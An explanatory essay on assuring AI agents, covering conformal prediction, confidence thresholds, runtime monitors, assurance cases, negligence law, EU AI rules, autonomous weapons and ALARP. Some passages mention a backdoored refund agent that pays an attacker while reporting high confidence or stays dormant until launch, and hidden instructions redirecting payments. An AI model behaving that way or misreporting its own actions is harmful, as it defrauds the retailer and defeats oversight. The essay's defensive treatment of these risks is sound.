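Conformal prediction can determine when an agent should act and when it should pass a case to staff. Suppose an agent assigns a probability to each of three decisions: pay, refuse or ask for a receipt. Its manager takes 99 past cases and notes the probability the agent gave to the right decision in each. She sorts these from highest to lowest, and the 90th is 0.3. For each new message, she keeps every decision with a probability of at least 0.3. This guarantees that the right decision will be among them at least 90% of the time. If only one decision remains, the agent acts. Otherwise, it passes the case to staff.

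The reasoning requires no theory of how the network works. If the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, it has a 90% chance of being among the top 90. With n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the method uses the past case ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. According to Kaulen and colleagues, one entrant in the verification competition uses conformal prediction for networks too large for an exact proof, but the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

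The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the old and new cases is equally probable. Drift breaks this assumption, and so does a fraudster who adjusts his messages after seeing which ones succeed. The guarantee is also an average over all messages, so it could hold even if the agent got every Spanish message wrong, as long as no more than a tenth of messages were in Spanish. The manager can fix this by calibrating each language separately, provided she has recognised that language might be a problem.

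The method's 10% limit on misses applies to all messages together, not separately to those on which the agent acts. Suppose the method narrows the options to a single decision for 8,000 of 10,000 messages, and the agent acts on those. The method allows 1,000 misses overall, and most will probably fall among those 8,000, because a longer list is more likely to include the right decision. If all 1,000 did, the agent would be wrong in 12.5% of the cases it handled.

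### Choosing a rejection threshold

If the manager cares mainly about the cases the agent handles itself, she can set a threshold directly. Suppose she has checked 10,000 cases and sorted them by a confidence score from either the agent or a separate validity predictor.

| Confidence | Cases | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 2,500 | 50 | 2% |
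| 0.60 to 0.85 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Below 0.60 | 500 | 150 | 30% |

The agent's coverage is the share of cases it handles. Suppose a mistake costs $40 on average, while an employee's review costs $2 and always finds the right answer.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate | Cost of mistakes | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | $12,480 | $0 | $12,480 |
| 0.60 | 95% | 1.7% | $6,480 | $1,000 | $7,480 |
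| 0.85 | 85% | 0.7% | $2,480 | $3,000 | $5,480 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.2% | $480 | $8,000 | $8,480 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.85. A $2 review is worth its cost when the chance of a $40 mistake is above 5%, which is true only of the two lowest groups. If a mistake cost $200, the limit would drop to 1% and the best threshold would be 0.95.

The result depends on how well the confidence score separates correct decisions from mistakes. The measured error rate is also uncertain, since 12 mistakes in 6,000 cases (0.2%) are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. If a backdoor makes the agent pay an attacker and report 99% confidence, no threshold in the table would send the case to staff.

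### Monitors, fallbacks and staged release

A runtime monitor watches the agent as it works and stops it before it breaks a limit. The monitor has to allow for the time it takes to stop the agent. Suppose the retailer allows $2,000 a day in goodwill payments. The agent can make one payment of up to $100 every 20 seconds, and stopping it takes two minutes. It could pay out another $600 in that time, so the monitor has to trigger the stop when the day's payments reach $1,400.

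This forecast uses only the agent's maximum speed and payment size, so it holds however opaque, erratic or corrupted the agent is, as long as the monitor reads the bank's records and not the agent's own reports of what it paid. However, on a busy day the monitor will stop some legitimate payments.

Many violations are harder to measure than spending. A detector might report a 5% chance that a customer's message contains someone else's private data. If the agent combines three such messages in one report, the chance that the report contains private data can reach 15%. A rule that blocks anything above 10% would pass each message and miss the combined risk unless the system added it up. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) therefore carries such probabilities through an agent's steps instead of turning each into a yes or no at the start. Its forecasts still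 depend on the accuracy of the detector's probabilities.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a fallback, a simpler mode of operation that is safe in itself. For the refund agent, this can mean holding payments until an employee has reviewed them. The fallback needs enough capacity, and two employees can't review all the held payments after Christmas. Stopping isn't safe in every setting. A self-driving car that halts in a tunnel creates a new danger, so its engineers need to plan how it will reach a safe place.

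Staged release limits the harm from faults that the other measures miss. The manager could give the agent 1% of cases in the first month, 10% in the second and all of them in the third. If the agent fails at random once in 1,000 cases, she has a 10% chance of seeing a failure among the first 100 cases and a 63% chance among the next 1,000. The early stages mainly catch common faults, while few customers are exposed to them. They won't reveal a backdoor that an attacker leaves unused until the full launch. The manager also has to repeat the stages whenever the supplier replaces the model.

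### Why software standards don't transfer directly

In industries such as rail, cars and chemicals, engineers already have standards for systems whose failure can kill people. The general standard is IEC 61508, which covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. The standard's second-highest safety level allows equipment that runs continuously fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years.

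Since nobody can test for that long, the standard relies on software development methods. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that fulfils it, review that code and measure how much of it the tests exercise. *What's Really Different with AI?*, by Nolte and colleagues, cites the engineer Philip Koopman's view that such rigour gives good grounds for believing a system safe before testing begins, so the tests only have to confirm it.

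These methods are much less effective for a neural network. An engineer can't trace the thirty-day limit to particular weights. Measuring how much code the tests exercise is nearly pointless, because a network runs almost the same multiplications for every message, so a single test can cover nearly all of them. Retraining can alter any part of the behaviour, so old test results are weak evidence of how the retrained network will behave. A backup network may fail on the same cases as the first if it was trained on the same data.

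Koopman has said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", referring to the V-shaped diagram of the traditional development process, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning is only part of the cause. A self-driving car programmed entirely with hand-written rules would also meet situations that its engineers hadn't foreseen. Similarly, a refund program with readable code could encounter a new kind of voucher, so the retailer would need to watch for unexpected behaviour after launch whether or not the program used machine learning.

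ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI components by how far existing methods apply to them. Some components can meet existing safety standards as they are, some need additional methods, and for the rest no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also distinguishes components that make safety decisions from those that can't affect them, and describes designs, such as the $100 cap, in which a simpler component keeps the AI within safe limits. It gives guidance but sets no requirements, and the committee behind it has been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set them.

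ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It applies to models that infer results "without being completely defined by human knowledge", which would include the refund agent's network but not the older refund program. It sets out a process for developing such models and monitoring them in use. But according to Nolte and colleagues, it takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle as given and gives no method for connecting them to measurements of the model.

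It is difficult to infer how safe a car is from the accuracy of its vision model. Suppose a camera system misses a pedestrian in 1% of video frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in ten frames in a row is 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. If the system instead misses only people in dark raincoats, who make up 1% of pedestrians, and misses them every time, its accuracy is still 99%, but the chance rises to 1%, which is too high for the car to be safe.

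### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim is true. In this framework, the main claim for any system is that it will do what it is meant to do within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life.

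For the refund agent, the manager would divide that claim into smaller ones and attach the evidence to each:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds $100 | An engineer's inspection of the payment service | Another way for the agent to pay |
| Fewer than 1% of handled cases go wrong | A random sample checked by staff | Drift, or leaked test cases |
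| Hidden instructions can't redirect a payment | Inspection of the label checks, plus attack tests | A rule that trusts the wrong field |
| Staff can stop the agent in two minutes | Timed drills | Too few staff on duty |

The first claim can be nearly as certain as a claim about ordinary software, while the second depends on statistics and stops being reliable when customers change. Stating the claims separately keeps strong evidence for one from creating false confidence in another. It also brings together people who normally work apart. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board and whose software passes security testing, but neither group checks whether an altered sensor image could make the robot move dangerously.

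People may write an assurance case to win approval and look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. The official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the hazards that led to the fire. The manager can reduce this risk by having someone who doesn't answer to her try to disprove each claim. She also has to reopen the case whenever the evidence may no longer apply, which for the second claim means every time the supplier replaces the model.

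## Foreseeability in law and in rules for weapons

If an assurance case turns out to be wrong and somebody gets hurt, a court may have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable to the people who built or ran the system. Foreseeability is the legal counterpart of predictability. Harm is foreseeable if a person taking reasonable care could have anticipated that kind of harm. Courts don't usually require anyone to have forecast the system's exact action, but they do consider what a developer should have known as well as what it knew.

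### The kind of harm and the path to it

People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so injure someone to whom they owed that care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how American negligence law should treat injuries caused by AI agents. In one example, an agent that controls the devices in a home turns on the stove while the resident is asleep. Something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

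To win a claim against the developer, the resident must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, two kinds of causation, and an injury. Foreseeability matters at three of these points:

| Element | What must be foreseeable | Who decides | In the stove case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Usually, a risk of harm to people like the claimant | Judge | An agent that can turn on a stove could injure people in the home |
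| Breach | Enough risk to call for a precaution that the developer didn't take | Jury | A careful developer might have made the resident confirm the command |
| Proximate cause | An injury "of the same general nature" as the risk | Usually the jury | Burns are a typical result of an unattended stove |

Suppose the agent had found a recipe in the resident's email and started heating a pan at 3 a.m. Probably nobody would have foreseen that, but the usual rule requires only that a fire be a foreseeable result of letting software operate a stove. The rule varies by state, however. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, while most other states still consider it when deciding duty, often by looking closely at the particular injury. A claim can also fail for lack of proximate cause if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

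Foreseeability therefore depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the harm. The resident's lawyer will call it a fire started by an appliance under the agent's control, which is easy to foresee. The developer's lawyer will say the fire started because an agent mistook an old email for an order to cook breakfast, which is almost impossible to foresee.

A failure rate can make harm foreseeable even when individual failures are not. Suppose the agent runs in two million homes and, in each home, has a one in ten million chance per night of dangerously turning on a stove. The developer can't tell which homes will be affected, but it can expect about 73 such events a year.

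The rate also helps to show whether the developer took enough care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For one home over a year, P is 365/10,000,000, or 0.0000365. If the average loss is $500,000, P × L is $18.25. A confirmation button that prevents the harm would be worth adding if it costs $5 per home per year, but not if it costs $50. Juries rarely do this calculation explicitly, but they weigh the same three things. A developer that never measured P can't rely on its ignorance if a reasonable developer would have run the tests.

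### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

Several legal scholars think AI undermines this doctrine. Yavar Bathaee asked in 2018 how a "reasonable person" could foresee a system's behaviour if its own builders couldn't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that nobody can say which precautions would have been enough without being able to forecast all the ways a system might cause harm. They add that a claimant who can't reconstruct the system's steps may be unable to prove fault or causation. Mark Chinen argues that a system that keeps learning by itself breaks the link between any human decision and the injury.

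Abungu replies that opacity and unpredictability come from the developer's choices. Engineers always decide which parts of a problem to leave unspecified. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. A developer who trains a large network specifies a measure of success and leaves the rules to the training program, usually because this gives better results. In Abungu's view, a developer who accepted unpredictability in exchange for performance shouldn't be able to use it to escape liability.

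Abungu considers three objections. The first is that such systems are inherently unpredictable, to which Abungu replies that developers could have designed them with more regard for known risks. The second is that AI companies invest heavily in interpretability, but Abungu regards this as trying to repair a problem after creating it. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way, but courts have long held that an industry's customs can be careless.

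The reply to the first objection is the weakest. Abungu suggests decision trees and small networks as more transparent alternatives, but no such model can understand a resident's spoken requests nearly as well as a large network, so the developer often has no transparent version of the same product to choose. The developer can still choose whether to sell the product and whether to connect it to a stove. That choice is a good reason to hold the developer responsible, but it supports liability without fault at least as well as it supports a looser test of foreseeability.

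The proposed change is modest. In states where the duty of care still depends on detailed facts, judges would accept as a general matter that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause on the facts, so a developer that had tested its agent well and added sensible limits could win. The proposal covers only personal injury, for which tort law offers stronger protection than for purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a customer wrongly denied a refund by a retailer's AI agent.

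Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, shifts the question to who is able to foresee the harm. Ordinary people predict one another by assuming shared experience and common sense, and these assumptions fail with AI. Developers could foresee more by testing, but have little incentive to do so. Rane lists several things that are foreseeable about AI behaviour even when a particular act is not:

- Its outputs can vary from one run to the next.
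- It will reflect patterns in its training data.
- People will not consistently foresee what it does.
- Its creators know to expect surprises, while consumers don't.
- Its creators are able to tell the public what is foreseeable about each system.

The experiments on repeated answers, mislabelled data and human forecasts support the first three. But these three are too general to settle a case alone, because almost any AI accident fits at least one of them. Rane therefore proposes that courts presume AI behaviour to be less predictable than human behaviour, and let a developer rebut this with evidence, including published analyses of the model's behaviour, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that others can check. This would encourage developers to test their models, which a rule based only on what they knew would discourage.

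In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and prevented the crash. The jury partly accepted this in August 2025, assigning about two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla. Rane's statement that the jury found the argument unconvincing is therefore only partly right.

### Who has to prove what

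Even if everyone agrees that a harm was foreseeable, the victim may be unable to prove what caused it. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) compares three legal routes to compensation. The choice of route matters in Abungu's other example, in which an agent that schedules operations gives a heart patient too low a priority and the patient dies before surgery.

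| Route | What the victim's side must prove | Difficulty in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone failed to take the required care, and this caused the harm | Showing which design or staffing decision was careless |
| Strict liability | A risk for which the defendant is responsible caused the harm | Showing that the delay, and not the illness alone, caused the death |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Showing that the low priority was a defect and not a defensible ranking |

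Fernández Llorca and colleagues identify four features of AI that make causation hard to prove. Many systems learn statistical associations instead of causes, so they may fail when conditions change. AI systems can also be opaque and unpredictable. Some continue to learn after they are sold, so the system an expert examines may have changed since the event in dispute.

One study uses imagined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools to examine how hard it is to prove a fault or defect. Even if the defendant cooperates and hands over its documents, training data and logs, as these cases assume, an expert would still face serious technical difficulties. Disclosure alone is therefore not enough, and the study recommends rules that ease the victim's burden of proof. Other scholars have suggested making the defendant prove its innocence, letting courts presume a defect,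 or imposing strict liability.

Easing the burden of proof will sometimes make a developer pay for harm that its system didn't cause, but keeping the current burden will leave some real victims without compensation. Better forecasts of AI behaviour won't settle the choice, because it is partly about who should bear the cost when neither side can find out what happened.

### What the EU requires before an accident

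The European Union's AI Act uses foreseeability to set what companies must do before anyone is hurt. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants should expect some employers to use the rankings to decide whom to dismiss, even if the manual forbids this.

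The EU AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate those that may arise from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. It must also use data gathered after launch to look for risks it did not foresee at the start.

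Three further articles deal with problems that make AI hard to predict. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output, and to describe foreseeable circumstances that could lower its accuracy or create risks. It doesn't require them to explain every decision from the network's internals. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can detect unexpected performance, override its output and stop it in a safe state. It also requires them to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's output.

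Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls for appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. The law sets no figure for any of these levels, so a provider could comply in every other respect and still not know whether, say, 62% accuracy under attack is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance, and examines how hard the requirements will be to implement given what researchers know about machine learning.

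These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. It left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) points out. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and labelling certain generated content | 2 August 2026 |
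| Marking the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

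High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk at all, so its supplier mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission explains that duty in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*.

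The new ban covers systems designed to make such images. It also covers a system whose design makes them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider hasn't installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. The word "reproducible" seems meant to exclude freak results, but the Regulation sets no minimum rate. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a prohibited image, a user who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. It is unclear whether a court would call that reproducible.

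### What the EU requires after an accident

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation and treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service from that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". By June 2026, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

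A victim doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier in several situations:

- If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
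- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes whatever the victim couldn't prove.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The stove fire case probably wouldn't need the last one, because a stove that turns itself on at night has obviously malfunctioned, but the hospital case probably would. The patient's family might show that the agent ranked heart patients too low in 40 of 500 similar cases. This evidence wouldn't show how the agent ranked this patient, but together with the medical records it could help persuade a court that a defect was likely. Reliability statistics can therefore help a victim who can't explain the system's decision.

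One of the manufacturer's defences also depends on foreseeability. A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence in a case where a mineral water bottle had exploded and injured a child. The company said that no available inspection could have found the fault in that bottle, but the court ruled against it because the industry already knew that reused bottles could explode. By the same reasoning, a developer who argues that nobody could have found a particular backdoor might fail, because developers already know that models can have backdoors. Courts have yet to decide how far this reasoning applies to AI.

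Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial loss. A customer who didn't get a refund has to use contract or consumer law instead. The Directive also doesn't help victims prove carelessness in a negligence claim. The Commission proposed a separate law for that in 2022, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

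### What a commander has to anticipate

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, but the law of armed conflict has two central rules that depend on forecasts. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting and military objects, and they may not use weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated". Commanders must make both judgements before the attack, and cancel or suspend it if either judgement turns out to be wrong.

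An autonomous weapon makes this harder because it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, so they have to predict how its sensors and software will respond to whatever is in the area.

Suppose such a weapon recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. In an area with 100 trucks of each kind, it would strike about 95 military trucks and one civilian truck. In an area with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, it would strike about 9.5 military trucks and 9.9 civilian ones. The error rates are the same in both areas, but in the second, more than half of the strikes hit civilian trucks. Even with the test results, a commander can't judge whether the attack is lawful without knowing what is in the area.

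Unpredictability also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the person who launched it knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who didn't expect the weapon to hit a market may not be guilty of that crime. The state may still be responsible for the attack, but that is separate from individual criminal liability.

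### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because the ban would cover use as well as design, a weapon might be lawful over open sea but forbidden in a city. The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time.

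The limits greatly reduce the need for a better forecast, because a weapon that searches one square kilometre of desert for ten minutes can encounter far fewer things than one that searches a province for a week. The ban is less precise, because the ICRC doesn't state how predictable a weapon must be. One state could accept a weapon with a 1% error rate as predictable enough, while another could reject the same weapon because nobody knows which trucks make up that 1%.

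States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In 2023, their group of experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit these weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their operations. The convention's members then gave the group until 2026 to draft the elements of an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. In September 2025, 42 states declared that its draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

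The UN General Assembly has pushed for faster progress. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that led to consultations in New York, and three voted against. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group's mandate led up to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. That mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, so states would still have to negotiate a treaty even if the group fully agreed on its report.

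### Whether a good test record is enough

Some military and legal experts argue that a weapon need not be explainable, because a commander doesn't need to understand a guided missile's electronics if tests show where it lands. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to anticipate an attack's effects, but doesn't expressly require them to explain how the weapon works. But a 2023 directive from the US Department of Defense calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, as well as realistic testing against opponents who adapt.

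Distinction depends on forecasting who will be hurt, and even a complete understanding of how a weapon works may not provide that forecast. A landmine's mechanism is easy to explain, and engineers can predict precisely how much pressure will set it off, but a commander who lays one still can't foresee whether a soldier or a child will step on it.

The argument for testing holds where the tests resemble the battlefield. By the 3/p rule, showing that a weapon strikes the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000 would take about 3,000 engagements without a mistake, under the conditions in which the weapon will be used. An enemy has a strong incentive to change those conditions by painting vehicles, deploying decoys or parking among civilian trucks. An explanation could then be useful because it might reveal what the weapon had been relying on. If engineers learned that the software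 recognised military trucks mainly by their canvas covers, a commander would know not to use it near a farmers' market. Current interpretability methods can't reliably supply such explanations for large networks, so a ban on every weapon without one would exclude most weapons that use these networks.

A strong record in demanding tests, combined with tight limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, therefore seems a better basis for using it than an explanation that nobody can check. This standard would be hard to meet for use in a city at war, because few tests can represent those conditions.

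### As low as reasonably practicable

Taddeo and colleagues, who defined predictability for national security, accept that engineers cannot remove all unpredictability. They recommend that organisations manage the resulting risk with a principle from British safety law, which requires people to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The principle goes back to a 1949 case about a coal miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. British regulators later divided risks into three bands. They normally forbid risks in the highest band, whatever the benefits. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable, and those in the lowest need only ordinary care. For members of the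 public, the middle band runs roughly from one death in a million people a year to one in 10,000.

Taddeo and colleagues apply the principle to the whole team of people and machines. Suppose a border unit uses an AI system to recommend which vehicles to stop. It makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. If analysts have time to check each one and catch 80% of the errors, the unit makes 40 wrong stops. If they are rushed and catch only 30%, it makes 140. The AI system is equally predictable in both cases, so an assessment of the software alone would not show that the rushed team makes more than three times as many mistakes.

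To apply ALARP, the unit looks for further precautions. Suppose a second review would cost $60,000 a year and halve the 40 wrong stops, each of which does $2,000 worth of harm. The review would prevent $40,000 of harm, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. ALARP would still require it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. British regulators have no fixed ratio, but people applying the test have used ratios from about 2 to 10, with higher ones for more serious risks.

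Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which, read literally, does not let them take cost into account. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the Act as a whole through the principles of precaution and proportionality, which brings it closer to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

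ALARP also has a weakness in national security, where the organisation that benefits from a system often judges its risks in secret. People stopped by mistake have little chance to argue that $2,000 undervalues the trouble caused to them.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation for the border unit used an assumed error rate of 2% for recommendations. The unit may not know the error rate of a new system. It can then use the highest rate that its evidence doesn't rule out, since an unknown rate can't be treated as zero.

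Suppose the unit runs 300 representative trials with its analysts and finds no wrong stops. By the 3/p rule, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 wrong stops a year. A second review that halved them would prevent up to $100,000 of harm for $60,000, so the unit should introduce it. If the unit ran 3,000 trials without a wrong stop, the upper limit would fall to 0.1%, or 10 wrong stops a year. The review would then prevent at most $10,000 of harm and cost six times that, which might count as grossly disproportionate. When the test is applied this way, an organisation that knows less must take more precautions, which gives it an incentive to run more trials.

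This works only if the trials resemble real use, and a smuggler who discovers which cars the system ignores can make a rare failure common. If nobody can assign a meaningful probability, as Zanotti and colleagues argue of some AI systems, the formula from *Carroll Towing* cannot be applied either, because it requires a value for P.

The unit can still act on the part of the risk it knows. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advised in 2001 that the less certain people are about how likely a harm is, the more weight they should give to how bad it would be. The unit could assume that a smuggler will find the weakness, and limit what the smuggler can gain from it by also stopping a random 2% of vehicles. It could also compare its precautions with established good practice, as British companies often do to show they have met the ALARP test without calculating anything.

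These steps reduce the risk, but they can't show that the remaining risk is tolerable. If the worst outcome is a missed parcel of cigarettes, the unit can reasonably go ahead and keep monitoring the results. If the worst outcome is an autonomous weapon attacking a crowded market, and neither tests nor outside limits can put an upper bound on its probability, ALARP provides no basis for using the weapon. Using it would mean accepting a risk of unknown size on behalf of the people in the market, and the case for the ICRC's proposed ban is strongest in such cases.
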